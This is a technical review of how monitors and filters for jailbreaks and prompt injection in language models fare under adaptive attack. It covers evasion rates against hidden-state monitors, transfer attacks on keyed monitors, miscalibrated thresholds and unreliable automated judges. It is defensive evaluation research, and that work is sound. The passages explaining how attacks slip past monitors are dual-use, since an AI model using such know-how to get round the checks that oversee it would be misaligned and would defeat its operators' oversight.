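In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked twelve published defences, much as some of them had attacked thirteen image defences in 2020. The original papers for most of the twelve reported attack success rates near zero. MetaSecAlign's paper, for example, reported 2% on a fixed benchmark, and Data Sentinel's reported almost no missed attacks.

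Some of these defences target jailbreaks and others target prompt injection (instructions hidden in material the model reads). For each defence, Nasr and colleagues chose the automated attack they thought most likely to work.

| Class | Defence | Threat | Success of adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting | Injection | Over 95% |
| | Prompt Sandwiching | Injection | Over 95% |
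| | RPO | Jailbreaks | 98% |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers | Jailbreaks | 100% |
| | StruQ | Injection | 100% |
| | MetaSecAlign | Injection | 96% |
| Filters | Protect AI Detector | Injection | Over 90% |
| | PromptGuard | Injection | Over 90% |
| | Model Armor | Injection | Over 90% |
| | PIGuard | Injection | 71% |
| Secret knowledge | Data Sentinel | Injection | Bypassed in every trial |
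| | MELON | Injection | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

The filters are the closest to prompt monitors. Three of them are small language models trained to tell harmless text from known attacks, and the fourth, Model Armor, is a proprietary Google product. The attacker could see each filter's confidence score and decision. Many of the successful injections read like routine office instructions, and Nasr and colleagues argue that a filter could not flag them without also flagging many harmless messages. They still think filters are worth running, because filters stop unsophisticated attackers and take few resources to run.

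This is strong evidence against trusting static tests of filters, but only indirect evidence about perplexity and entropy. None of the four filters is described as measuring the guarded model's uncertainty, and the tests used only prompt injections. An injected instruction can be an ordinary sentence that does harm only because of where it appears. A jailbreak has to convey a harmful request somehow, which may give a monitor more to detect.

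The study also changes what counts as a serious attack on a prompt monitor. Nasr and colleagues found gradient-based attacks on language models unreliable and generally recommend methods that work directly with text. Their automated search needs only the system's responses and scores, so having useless gradients doesn't protect a monitor from it. In a contest to break the defences, more than 500 people collectively succeeded every time on a selected set of scenarios, while the automated search succeeded 69% of the time.

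Nasr and colleagues gave their attacks a large computing budget because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how much computation that would take. They don't regard a defence as secure if a cluster of GPUs can defeat it in a day. An operator worried mainly about casual misuse could reasonably use a lower standard.

### Monitors that read internal states

A monitor that reads the guarded model's internal state has more information than one that reads only text. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, tested whether this helps against an informed attacker. They attacked four such monitors:

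- **HiddenDetect** compares the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that its layers compute, with a "refusal direction" associated with replies such as "Sorry". Hidden states that point too far in that direction trigger an alarm.
- **SaP** defines a safe region of hidden states, bounded by flat surfaces, and flags any prompt that falls outside it.
- **HSF** feeds hidden states from the last layer to a small classifier.
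- **GradSafe** compares the gradients that a prompt produces with those of known harmful prompts.

The paper sets each monitor's threshold on 200 harmless prompts, aiming for a false positive rate of 5%, and tests each monitor on 500 harmless prompts and 500 attacks adapted from GCG. The table also includes a fifth monitor, MTK, which is the paper's own design.

| Monitor | Llama 2: attack success | Llama 2: TPR | Llama 2: joint evasion | Vicuna: attack success | Vicuna: TPR | Vicuna: joint evasion |
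|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiddenDetect | 0.81 | 0.04 | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.90 |
| SaP | 0.62 | 0.00 | 0.62 | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.92 |
| HSF | 0.67 | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.90 |
| GradSafe | 0.57 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.00 | 0.81 |
| MTK | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.17 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.13 |

In a separate test at about the same false positive rate, HiddenDetect caught 83% of ordinary GCG attacks, SaP 73% and GradSafe 71%. Detection fell to nearly zero once the attacker took the monitor into account, as it had with image detectors.

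Zhang and colleagues calculated joint evasion by multiplying the attack's success rate by the share of attacks the monitor missed. The product is the true joint rate only if success and detection are independent, and they may well not be. Changes that hide a prompt from the monitor may also stop the prompt from working, which would make the true rate lower. Or the search may fail on some requests, leaving prompts that neither work nor escape detection, which would make the true rate higher.

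Without assuming independence, we can still put limits on the joint rate $J$. If $A$ is the attack's success rate and $M$ is the monitor's miss rate, then

$$\max(0,\; A + M - 1) \;\le\; J \;\le\; \min(A, M)$$

For HiddenDetect on Llama 2, $A$ is 0.81 and $M$ is 0.96, so the joint rate must be between 0.77 and 0.81. HiddenDetect therefore fails whether or not the two events are independent. The joint rate for HSF on Llama 2 is less certain, with a range of 0.39 to 0.67. For MTK, the range is 0 to 0.24 on Llama 2 and 0.03 to 0.15 on Vicuna.

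A second team got a similar result with a different monitor. JBShield scores each prompt for a "toxic" concept and a "jailbreak" concept in the model's hidden states, and flags it only if both scores are high. Its designers had reported that in some settings no attacks succeeded, including some that tried to weaken the toxic score. *Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026) presents a stronger attack that succeeded 46% of the time on average across five configurations on Llama 3, with a high of 53%. It typically left the jailbreak score high but suppressed the toxic score, which was enough to avoid a flag. Recalibrating the monitor with more examples did not fix this.

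### Following a prompt through the layers

Zhang and colleagues designed MTK (Manifold Trajectory Kinetics) to avoid these weaknesses. It uses every layer instead of one or a few, and the order of a prompt's neighbours instead of their exact distances.

The monitor stores the hidden states of 800 harmless and 800 harmful prompts. When a new prompt $x$ arrives, it ranks all 1,600 by their distance from $x$ at each layer $\ell$ and finds the closest harmless one:

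$$r_\ell(x) = \min\{k : \text{the } k\text{-th nearest stored prompt at layer } \ell \text{ is harmless}\}$$

If the two nearest prompts are harmful and the third is harmless, the rank is 3. To reduce noise, MTK averages the ranks of the ten nearest harmless prompts instead of using only the nearest one's rank. The average is 5.5 if the ten nearest prompts are all harmless, and 9.5 if the four nearest are harmful and the next ten are harmless.

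The result is a sequence with one number per layer. A harmless prompt should stay close to other harmless prompts throughout. Zhang and colleagues found that jailbreaks tend to start near harmful requests, because they contain one, and drift towards harmless prompts in later layers as the model moves towards answering. MTK flags unusual sequences with a standard anomaly detector trained only on harmless prompts, so it needs no examples of jailbreaks. Against ten kinds of static attack, its average AUROC was between 0.92 and 0.95 on each of four models.

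Under adaptive attack, MTK's TPR was 0.85 on Vicuna and 0.76 on Llama 2. MTK did far better than the other four monitors, but how much this means depends on how strong the attack was.

The attacker can't follow MTK's gradient because ranks change in jumps, as rounded pixel values do. Zhang and colleagues instead gave GCG three substitute objectives that roughly track the ranks, and tried each with nine weights on Llama 2. The joint evasion rate never exceeded 0.19. This search was more thorough than most designers run on their own monitors, but there are several reasons to think a stronger attack exists.

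All 27 attempts used the same underlying algorithm, which had to work with approximations of the real score. The attacks that Nasr and colleagues found most effective don't need gradients and could use MTK's score directly. Hidden gradients made many image defences look stronger to their designers than they were, and this test can't rule out the same problem here.

The results were also erratic. With one objective, the TPR went from 0.95 to 0.76, 0.95 and 0.71 as the weight on evasion increased. This suggests that each setting used few prompts or that the search often got stuck. The TPR averaged 0.85 across all 27 settings, but that includes seven in which the attack almost never worked and MTK caught everything. In another setting, MTK caught only 29% of attacks, although few of the attacks there got a harmful answer.

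Zhang and colleagues report each setting separately, but a real attacker can try several on the same request. If three settings each had a joint evasion rate of 0.18 and their successes were independent, at least one would succeed 45% of the time. The successes are probably not independent, so the true rate would be lower. The chance that at least one setting succeeds is still the rate that matters for a white-box attacker, who can test prompts privately before sending any.

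A smaller problem is that some of the harmful stored prompts come from AdvBench, which also supplied the requests behind the attacks, so an attack may be unusually close to the request it was built from. When Zhang and colleagues varied the sources of the stored prompts, AUROC on Llama 2 averaged 0.88, compared with 0.94 in the main test. MTK's TPR against ordinary GCG attacks fell from 93% at a 5% FPR to 74% at 1% and 19% at 0.1%. None of these figures measures false alarms on real traffic.

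Zhang and colleagues accept that a future attack might keep a jailbreak's hidden states close to those of harmless prompts at every layer and still get a harmful answer. MTK is robust only if such an attack is impossible or very hard.

Derya and Sunar give a more specific reason why evasion might be hard, arguing that an attacker has two conflicting goals. Their replacement for JBShield, RTV, measures how strongly the hidden states point in the refusal direction at several layers and positions, which gives 15 numbers per prompt. It then uses Mahalanobis distance, as some image detectors did, to flag prompts whose numbers are far from those of both harmless and plainly harmful prompts. An attack therefore has to suppress refusal to get an answer while keeping a normal pattern across the layers to evade RTV.

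In Derya and Sunar's own white-box test, the best attack on RTV succeeded only 7% of the time and needed 13 times as much computation. This is encouraging, partly because RTV's signal is tied to suppressing refusal, which a jailbreak must do. But harmless prompts don't trigger refusal either, so a jailbreak that produced the same refusal pattern as a harmless prompt would pass. Current attacks suppress refusal in a way that RTV can detect, but other possible attacks may not. Derya and Sunar acknowledge that other researchers have already evaded monitors that apply Mahalanobis distance to raw hidden states.

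MTK and RTV have so far faced adaptive attacks only from their own designers. The odds test for images also withstood its designers' attacks before two other groups broke it.

### Monitors with a secret key

Keeping a trained image detector secret helped little, because attacks developed on a copy also worked on the original. Aremu, Ognev and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking*, tried to make a copy of an LLM monitor useless to attackers by building randomness into the monitor.

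One defence uses a secret key to choose random directions in the model's hidden states, then fine-tunes the model so that its hidden states move towards those directions when a reply breaks the operator's rules, and away from them otherwise. The monitor measures how closely the hidden states match the secret directions over the whole reply. It monitors replies, not prompts, but it faces the same kind of attacker.

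Aremu and colleagues assume that this attacker knows the method, has the original model and can build any number of monitors with other keys, but can't query the real monitor or see its decisions. This limit on access fits an operator who silently records alarms and reviews them later. It fits less well if the operator blocks flagged replies, because the attacker can then see which replies were flagged.

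At a 1% false positive rate, attacks built against a monitor with a different key evaded the real one on 37% of harmful replies. Similar attacks evaded three monitors without keys 79%, 85% and 93% of the time, with the highest rate against an ordinary classifier of hidden states. An attacker can't recover a random direction by training a classifier, but anyone who trains an ordinary classifier on the same model finds roughly the same direction as the original, so attacks on the copy also work on the original.

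However, a static version of the same attack algorithm, which ignored monitoring, evaded the keyed monitor 68% of the time. Aremu and colleagues attribute the drop to 37% to the mismatch between keys, which explains why adapting to the wrong key doesn't help, but not why it makes the attack so much worse. An attacker who knows about the monitor is free to ignore it, so 68% is the more relevant figure. Two of the three monitors without keys were also slightly easier to evade with the static attack, which suggests that the adaptive attack was weak. The better attack on each monitor evaded the keyed one 68% of the time and the others between 88% and 93% of the time. The key still seems to help, but by less than the 37% figure suggests.

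A stronger attacker might look for replies that escape detection under any key. Aremu and colleagues tested 1,000 candidate replies on four monitors with different keys, and only 16 evaded all four. Six of those 16 (38%) also evaded a fifth monitor, about the same rate as for attacks built against one key. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 18% to 61%.

With a 37% evasion rate, the monitor's protection depends on how many harmful replies the attacker needs. An attacker who needs only one has a good chance of going unnoticed, but one who needs three would escape detection on all of them only about 5% of the time, if the chances are independent. The fine-tuning also slightly weakens the model, lowering its score on a coding benchmark by 2.2 percentage points.

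The two defences in Nasr and colleagues' study that rely on secret knowledge did worse because an attacker could succeed without knowing the secret. MELON runs the model a second time with a hidden substitute for the user's request, and raises an alarm if the model takes the same actions both times. The automated search, with no knowledge of this design, evaded MELON 76% of the time by finding injections that worked only in the first run.

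### Next-token entropy

Nobody appears to have published an adaptive test of a monitor based on next-token entropy. The evaluation of CPD Online did not include one, and *What Intermediate Layers Know* reports only static tests. *TERM* (2026), an entropy-guided defence, was evaluated on seven kinds of jailbreak, including some in readable language, but this test was also static because every defence in the comparison faced the same attack prompts. The prediction that entropy monitors will fail against informed attackers is therefore untested.

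The closest evidence comes from tests of perplexity monitors. A white-box attacker can calculate entropy as easily as perplexity, since both come from the same next-token probabilities. An adaptive attack on an entropy monitor might well succeed less often and need more computation, but still work much of the time.

Entropy could be harder to control, because one changed token can affect it at every later position and CPD Online adds up even small increases. Only testing can show whether this would slow down a good search, and the result will depend on the threshold. Perplexity filters held up better at strict settings, so CPD Online, which has a high false-positive rate, might do fairly well in an adaptive test but still raise too many false alarms to use on its own.

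## Audits of how prompt monitors are evaluated

False alarms can make a monitor useless even if no one tries to evade it. Suppose 1,000 of a million prompts are attacks, and a monitor flags 90% of attacks and 1% of harmless prompts. It catches 900 attacks but also flags 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless prompts, so only about one alarm in 12 is real. For half the alarms to be real while the monitor still catches 90% of attacks, it would have to flag only about 0.09% of harmless prompts.

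How much this matters depends on what the system does with flagged prompts. If it passes them to a slower classifier, that classifier has to read only 1.1% of the traffic, which may be worthwhile. If it refuses them, nearly 10,000 harmless requests go unanswered. Both figures are based on the FPR the designers measured, which often differs from the FPR in use.

### Thresholds set on the wrong prompts

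Tehabsim and colleagues tested four monitors that read a model's internal state: MTK, GradSafe, HiddenDetect and a linear probe (a simple classifier trained on hidden states). They ran these monitors, along with windowed perplexity for comparison, on four models and twelve families of published jailbreaks that had not been adapted to the monitors.

They first set each threshold to give an FPR of 5% on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated set of instructions. MTK's FPR stayed close to 5% on other Dolly prompts. On ToxicChat, which contains prompts from real chatbot users, it flagged 11.6% to 27.2% of harmless prompts, depending on the model. In the example above, that would mean 116,000 to 272,000 false alarms.

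Even with a sample of only 200, chance alone should rarely push the FPR above about 9%. When Tehabsim and colleagues calibrated MTK on equally small samples of ToxicChat, its FPR was lower than with the Dolly threshold, so the kind of prompt mattered more than the sample size. The reference data for MTK and the linear probe also included Dolly prompts, which probably made other Dolly prompts score as especially normal and lowered the threshold. On WildChat, a second set of real users' prompts, 19 of the 20 combinations of monitor and model had an FPR above 5%.

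An operator can fix this by calibrating the monitor's threshold on real traffic, but the monitor then catches fewer attacks. MTK's average TPR fell from 96.5% to 57.0% on Llama-2 and from 93.3% to 74.2% on Llama-3. The threshold behind the 96.5% figure would have flagged nearly a quarter of ordinary users' prompts.

Stricter thresholds can miss their target by even more. *SALLIE* (2026) proposes a hidden-state monitor for text and images, with a threshold chosen to flag at most 0.1% of harmless validation prompts. The version built on Google's Gemma model flagged 6% of harmless text prompts in testing, 60 times the limit. Most of the false alarms came from two datasets, so an operator could see a similar jump if a new group of users wrote in an unfamiliar style.

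Very low FPRs are also hard to verify. In a test with 500 harmless prompts, an FPR of 0.1% produces an average of 0.5 false alarms. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.1%, a tester needs about 3,000 harmless prompts without a false alarm, and the prompts have to resemble real traffic.

### High AUROC with almost no detection

The table gives the range of Tehabsim and colleagues' results across the four models. The TPRs are averages over the twelve attack families, with thresholds set on real users' prompts.

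| Monitor | FPR on ToxicChat with the 5% Dolly threshold | Mean AUROC | Mean TPR at 5% FPR | Mean TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 11.6–27.2% | 0.912–0.962 | 55.4–74.2% | 12.5–36.9% |
| Linear probe | 12.4–19.8% | 0.881–0.950 | 40.3–70.5% | 18.8–41.6% |
| GradSafe | 7.8–30.4% | 0.786–0.947 | 35.0–69.7% | 17.8–22.0% |
| HiddenDetect | 2.6–9.8% | 0.591–0.930 | 8.5–52.9% | 0.8–26.8% |
| Windowed perplexity | 12.2–17.4% | 0.521–0.595 | 12.1–25.2% | 8.5–17.1% |

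At an FPR of 1%, no internal monitor caught more than 41.6% of attacks on average. The linear probe reached that figure on Llama-3, where MTK had the higher AUROC (0.962 against 0.938) but caught only 17.4%. Choosing between them by AUROC would have meant picking the worse monitor for that setting. Tehabsim and colleagues had to adapt HiddenDetect and, on three of the models, GradSafe, so the table is not a fair ranking in general.

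A short calculation shows how little a high AUROC guarantees. The curve of TPR against FPR never falls, so if the TPR is $t$ when the FPR is $\alpha$, the curve is no higher than $t$ up to that point and no higher than 1 after it. The area under it, the AUROC, is therefore at most $\alpha t + (1-\alpha)$, which gives

$$t \;\ge\; 1 - \frac{1-\mathrm{AUROC}}{\alpha}$$

At an FPR of 5%, an AUROC of 0.96 guarantees a TPR of only 20%, and an AUROC of 0.95 doesn't guarantee a TPR above zero. At an FPR of 1%, only an AUROC above 0.99 guarantees a TPR above zero.

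MTK came close to the worst case on SAA, an attack family whose prompts combine a fixed template with a machine-optimised string. On Llama-3, its AUROC was 0.918, but its TPR at a 5% FPR was 0.2%. If the scores of attacks and harmless prompts had followed two bell curves of equal width, the same AUROC would have meant a TPR of about 63%. The SAA prompts apparently had nearly identical scores, just below those of about 8% of harmless prompts, so a threshold set for a 5% FPR missed almost all of them.

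On Llama-2, the threshold happened to fall at the edge of such a cluster. Loosening it until the FPR rose from 5.4% to 7.6% increased the TPR from 11.4% to 100%. Two thresholds with similar FPRs can therefore provide very different protection, and ordinary sampling error in the calibration set could determine which one an operator uses.

The published SAA prompts all contained the same underlying request, which might have explained why their scores were so similar. Tehabsim and colleagues therefore made 850 new prompts, each with a different request. On Llama-3, MTK caught 0.7% of these with the optimised string and 96.9% without it, so the string evidently kept MTK from recognising the requests.

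Windowed perplexity caught every prompt in the original SAA family on Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral, even at an FPR of 1%. On Vicuna it caught a quarter. It did badly on fluent attacks, as in other static tests, but on Llama-2 at 1% FPR it still caught more on average than MTK (17.1% against 12.5%). Running the two together would have closed MTK's largest gap on three models, but caused some extra false alarms.

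### What the monitor has seen before

MTK compares each new prompt with a stored set of harmless and harmful ones, so whether it flags a prompt depends on which examples the developer put in that set. When Tehabsim and colleagues redrew the set at random and kept everything else fixed, the detection rate for SAA on Mistral ranged from 0% to 100%.

They then deliberately replaced 200 of the 800 harmful prompts in the reference set with ones built like SAA attacks, and reset the threshold each time. As a control, they replaced the same 200 with ordinary harmful prompts. Each figure below is an average over three reference sets at the 5% setting.

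| Model | SAA caught: original set | SAA caught: control | SAA caught: SAA-like prompts added | Other families caught: original set | Other families caught: SAA-like prompts added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 4.0% | 0.0% | 70.6% | 61.0% | 56.4% |
| Llama-3 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 100% | 78.5% | 72.7% |
| Vicuna | 1.1% | 0.9% | 100% | 56.3% | 49.2% |
| Mistral | 43.8% | 35.7% | 32.4% | 47.2% | 9.5% |

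On three models the change largely or completely fixed the problem, with a modest loss elsewhere. On Mistral it made detection of SAA slightly worse and nearly eliminated detection of everything else. This seems to be because MTK flags prompts whose neighbours are unusual, not prompts close to harmful ones. On the other three models, SAA prompts originally had even fewer harmful neighbours than harmless prompts. A developer who adds examples in response to each new attack would have to retest every known attack each time.

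The random seeds in MTK's published configuration also performed unusually well. Tehabsim and colleagues compared each model's published seed with about 50 others. By mean AUROC, the published seed ranked second on Llama-2 and first on the other three models. Seeds chosen without regard to the results would do this well less than one time in a million. The differences in AUROC were small, but the published figures are probably close to MTK's best case.

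Monitors that learn from examples can also come to rely on irrelevant features. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained linear probes on 18 datasets, 11 of which contained only attacks or only harmless text. A probe can do well on such data by recognising which dataset a text came from. If all the emails come from a harmless dataset, for example, the probe may treat anything that looks like an email as safe.

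On Llama-3.1, the AUROC was 0.996 under the usual method, which tests on unseen prompts from the same datasets used in training. It fell to 0.912 when Fomin held out each dataset in turn and trained on the rest. Across four models, the drop was between 8.0 and 16.5 points. Some of the drop may be an artefact, because the lower figure pools scores from separately trained probes that may not share a scale. But accuracy on individual datasets also fell, by as much as 25 points, and a separate classifier identified a prompt's dataset from internal features 96.6% of the time. The entropy-trend monitor, whose ranking reversed when the harmless prompts changed, may have had a similar problem.

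Fomin's 0.912 estimates how well a probe will do on attacks from an unfamiliar source, which is closer to what an operator needs than 0.996. It is still a static result, because nobody in the experiment was trying to fool the probe.

### A perplexity filter that never fired

*Breaking the Assumptions* reports that a perplexity filter flagged none of 3,000 records of human-readable jailbreaks, 346 of which got a harmful answer. The result agrees with earlier static tests, in which perplexity missed every jailbreak written by a person, but the evidence is weaker than the number 3,000 suggests.

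The 3,000 records come from 100 prompts, each sent to six models and scored at five thresholds. A prompt that stays below the lowest threshold must also stay below the other four, so there were at most 600 separate tests of the filter. If the filter measured every prompt's perplexity with the same model, there were only 100. Zero alarms in 3,000 independent trials would put the detection rate below 0.1% with 95% confidence, while zero in 100 puts it below about 3%. Either rate is too low for a filter that operators hope will catch most attacks.

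The filter tested in *Breaking the Assumptions* flagged nothing, but a broken filter would have done the same. A test on some GCG attacks, which perplexity filters usually catch, would have ruled this out, but the paper reports no such check. It also claims that jailbreaks have perplexities at or below those of harmless prompts, but its main text gives no figures for harmless prompts. The filter compares stretches of ten tokens with a baseline, whereas Alon and Kamfonas used a fixed threshold on the whole prompt, so the result doesn't transfer exactly to their method.

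A filter that never fires shouldn't change how often attacks succeed. In the audit, however, the success rate on Microsoft's Phi-4 fell from 24% without the filter to 11% with it, and the rate on Gemma rose from zero to 5%. On a DeepSeek model, the success rate was 1.2%, or 6 of 500 records. Since 6 is not a multiple of 5, the number of thresholds, at least one prompt must have succeeded at some thresholds and failed at others. Presumably, either the models wrote new replies for each run or the judge scored the same replies differently.

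Random variation alone would rarely produce a drop as large as the one on Phi-4. *Breaking the Assumptions* also describes 803 records as filtered by a "token-ratio heuristic" without a signal above the threshold. It is unclear whether these records were blocked. Blocking could explain the drop on Phi-4 but not the rise on Gemma.

The idle filter serves as an accidental control for the rest of the audit. One of the audit's main findings is that SmoothLLM, the defence that alters random characters, made Phi-4 less safe by raising the attack success rate from 24% to 38%. But the idle filter, which did nothing, changed the same model's rate by 13 points. SmoothLLM may still have made the model less safe, but showing this would require several repeated runs with and without the defence.

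### Filters that read the content

Xin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, reached a more favourable conclusion about a different kind of monitor. They ran ten published attacks on seven models and passed the results through six filters, most of which judge what a text is about rather than how unusual it is. They found that nearly every attack was detectable by at least one filter, so studies that attack an unfiltered model probably overstate the danger.

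PromptGuard, one of the six filters, caught almost every attack but also flagged every harmless prompt in the test. With PromptGuard included, the claim that "at least one filter" detects an attack would be true of almost any attack.

Better support comes from o3, an OpenAI reasoning model that Xin and colleagues simply asked to assess each prompt and its reply. It missed at most 9% of the prompts from any attack. It wrongly flagged 14% of harmless prompts, but these were matched to harmful ones by topic, and the rate would probably be lower on ordinary traffic. It took about seven seconds and cost about one cent per prompt. LlamaGuard was much faster and wrongly flagged 6% of harmless prompts, but it missed as many as 48% of the prompts from one attack.

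GradSafe was the only one of the six monitors that measured a language model's internal signals. It caught none of the prompts from an attack that disguises harmful requests as programming tasks, regardless of which of the seven models they targeted. It also wrongly flagged 12% of the matched harmless prompts.

All these attacks were static. In a small adaptive test, Xin and colleagues let one attack keep revising its prompts until the reply also passed OpenAI's moderation filter. This raised its success rate against the filter from 28.4% to 88.3%, compared with 97.6% without the filter. They emphasise that the filter made the attack take more effort, but the average number of rounds rose only from 2.0 to 3.4. Content filters seem to be good at stopping people who reuse known jailbreaks, but this test gives little reason to expect much more from the moderation filter. Xin and colleagues did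 not run the same test on o3.

### Errors by the judges

Success rates and joint evasion rates depend on how each reply is judged for harm. Researchers usually use an automated judge, and different judges can give very different results. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested an attack that translates requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. Its measured success rate was 96.0% with a judge that looks for refusal phrases, 62.7% with a trained classifier, and 2.7% with a language model that scores how specific and convincing the reply is.

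In a manual check of 50 final replies from one model, 31 only translated the request back into English. Those replies contain no refusal, so the phrase-matching judge counted them as jailbreaks. The attack ranked first of eight under two judges and last under the third.

Jailbreak judges vary in how well they match human labels. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) tested six judges on two sets of labelled replies. The best, JADES, agreed with people 92.3% and 95.2% of the time on the two sets, and wrongly flagged 5.8% and 3.9% of unsuccessful replies. The JailbreakBench judge had an accuracy of 85.5% on the second set, but only 64.7% of the replies it flagged were real jailbreaks. One of the two sets came from JADES's designers, but JADES also did best on the other.

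*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports much worse results. People labelled 6,642 replies that one judge had flagged and considered only 1,437 (22%) harmful. Four other judges, tested on a balanced subset, were right only slightly more often than chance. Majority voting did not solve the problem because the judges tended to make the same mistakes.

The two studies conflict less than they appear to, because the second used only replies that one judge had already flagged as harmful, rightly or wrongly. Many of these were hard cases, so the near-chance accuracy doesn't apply to replies in general. But a strong attack selects replies in the same way. Suppose an attack generates 1,000 replies, 10 of them harmful. A judge that wrongly flags 5.8% of the harmless replies raises 57 false alarms and at most 10 true ones. If the researcher counts the attack as successful on a request when the judge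 flags any reply, the reported success rate mostly reflects the judge's mistakes.

Judges can also miss real jailbreaks. The *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) checked its judge on 400 labelled examples and found that it wrongly flagged 2.3% of unsuccessful replies but missed 23.6% of real jailbreaks, including a third of those in biology. Its success rates for single attempts are therefore probably too low. With repeated attempts, false positives matter more. If the errors were independent, 30 unsuccessful replies would produce at least one false success about half the time.

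If a judge flags a share $a$ of harmless replies and misses a share $b$ of harmful ones, a true harmful rate $p$ shows up as

$$r = p(1-b) + (1-p)\,a$$

The judges used in the *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) have an $a$ of 37.9% and a $b$ of 16.4%. At these rates, a system that gives harmful replies 10% of the time would appear to do so 42% of the time, and one that gives them 30% of the time would appear to do so 52% of the time. The two systems are still ranked correctly, which is why the benchmark relies on comparisons with a reference system, but the measured difference is 9 points instead of 20. A researcher who knows $a$ and $b$ can solve for $p$ if both error rates are the same for every system.

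Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, compared two popular judges on 5.27 million replies. The attack success rates from the two judges differed by up to 25% for some attacks and 24% for some models. A defence that changes how a model writes could therefore look effective only because it confuses the judge. They recommend checking about 100 replies by hand for each new attack or defence, which would expose a large bias but not a small one. If 10 of the 100 verdicts were wrong, the true error rate could be from about 5% to 18%.

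Hand checks can also show that people mean different things by "harmful". Tehabsim and colleagues looked at 40 replies that a standard judge had labeled harmful and found only three that contained harm someone could act on. *A Coin Flip for Safety* used a looser definition, under which instructions that wouldn't work still counted if the model was trying to comply. Tehabsim and colleagues measured only how many attack prompts each monitor caught, not how many harmful answers it prevented.

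### Catching the attacks that fail

That choice avoids the judges' errors, but a monitor can catch many attack prompts without preventing much harm. Luo, Deng and colleagues (*Measuring the Wrong Thing*, 2026) studied a monitor that uses the model's attention patterns to score how harmful a prompt looks. They put 100 harmful requests into jailbreak templates and sent them to Llama-3.1, which gave harmful answers to 27 of them.

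With the threshold set for an FPR of 5%, the monitor blocked 31 of the 73 failed attacks (42.5%) but only 4 of the 27 successful ones (14.8%). Its AUROC for distinguishing successful attacks from failed ones was 0.220, so it usually scored successful attacks as safer than failed ones. A plausible explanation is that the model's refusals depend on the same signs of harm as the monitor's scores. If a template hides those signs well enough to prevent a refusal, it may also keep the monitor from blocking the prompt.

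Zhang and colleagues estimated the joint evasion rates for MTK and its rivals by multiplying the attack's success rate by the monitor's miss rate. Luo and colleagues' monitor missed 65 of the 100 attacks, so the same method would predict a joint rate of 27% × 65%, or about 18%. The actual rate was 23%, so multiplying makes the defence look better than it is with a monitor like this one.

With only 27 successes, the gap between the two blocking rates could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 45 points. The reversed ranking is better established, since it also appeared on other models and attacks and with a second judge. Luo and colleagues still see some value in the monitor, which cut the number of harmful answers from 27 to 23. Random blocking with the same number of false alarms would have stopped fewer.

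They also trained a classifier on the same internal signals to predict which attacks would succeed. Its AUROC was 0.930 on new requests in familiar templates, 0.875 on an unfamiliar type of template and 0.725 on a separate collection of jailbreaks. The signals therefore contain information about success, but much of what the classifier learned was specific to the attacks in its training data.

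## What a credible robustness claim would contain

A monitor's TPR on known jailbreaks gives an operator little idea of how it would fare against someone who has studied it. A more useful claim would have this form: an attacker who knows $K$, sends at most $Q$ queries and uses at most $B$ of computing has a joint evasion rate of at most $p$, while the monitor flags at most a share $\alpha$ of the harmless prompts in traffic $T$. In symbols, for every attack $a$ within those limits,

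$$\Pr[a \text{ gets the harmful answer and raises no alarm}] \le p, \qquad \mathrm{FPR}_T \le \alpha$$

An operator might claim that an attacker who has the monitor's code but can't see its scores, and who is limited to 1,000 queries and \$1,000 of computing, gets a harmful answer unnoticed on at most 1% of requests. The operator might also claim that the monitor flags at most 0.1% of harmless prompts from the operator's users. An attacker who exceeded the 1% rate within those limits would prove the first claim false.

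No experiment can cover every possible attack. Nasr and colleagues argue that the most evaluators can do is try as hard as possible to break a defence and fail. The evidence for a robustness claim is therefore a record of serious attempts to break the monitor, and checks, like those used for image defences, that show whether the same attempts would have broken a weak monitor.

### Why each part is needed

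A credible claim has to include the attacker's access to the model and what the attacker learns from the monitor, whether its score, its decision or nothing. An operator who refuses flagged prompts reveals the decision every time. Testers need to know everything that the attacker in the claim is allowed to know. Nasr and colleagues recommend giving human testers the details of every defence in the system.

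Queries and computing need separate limits because an attacker can often do most of the computing elsewhere. In its standard setup, GCG uses 512 queries in each of 500 steps, or 256,000 in total, to produce one 20-token string. A limit of 1,000 queries per account prevents anyone from running GCG directly on the system, but an attacker can still run it on a copy and send only the result.

The joint evasion rate has to be measured by counting the attempts that both got the harmful answer and escaped the monitor, since multiplying the separate rates can be badly wrong. Someone also has to check the counted successes. Nasr and colleagues verified all of theirs by hand, because a search that uses an automated judge can find inputs that fool the judge instead of the model.

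A credible robustness claim must limit false alarms, because otherwise a monitor could satisfy it by flagging everything. Tehabsim and colleagues recommend reporting where the calibration prompts came from, the false positive rate on traffic like the operator's, and the true positive rate for each family of attacks at the same threshold. For monitors that store reference prompts, they recommend repeating the test with several sets of those prompts.

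A credible robustness claim would report detection rates separately for each attack family, because an average can hide a family that the monitor nearly always misses. In one study, 11 of 16 combinations of an internal monitor and a model had at least one sizeable family on which the AUROC was 0.85 or more, but the monitor caught fewer than 20% of the attacks at a target false positive rate of 5%. An attacker who tries several published methods will soon find such a family, and the average will then understate the risk.

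### How many attempts a test needs

If the true evasion rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no evasions in $n$ independent attempts is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that the result leaves plausible:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

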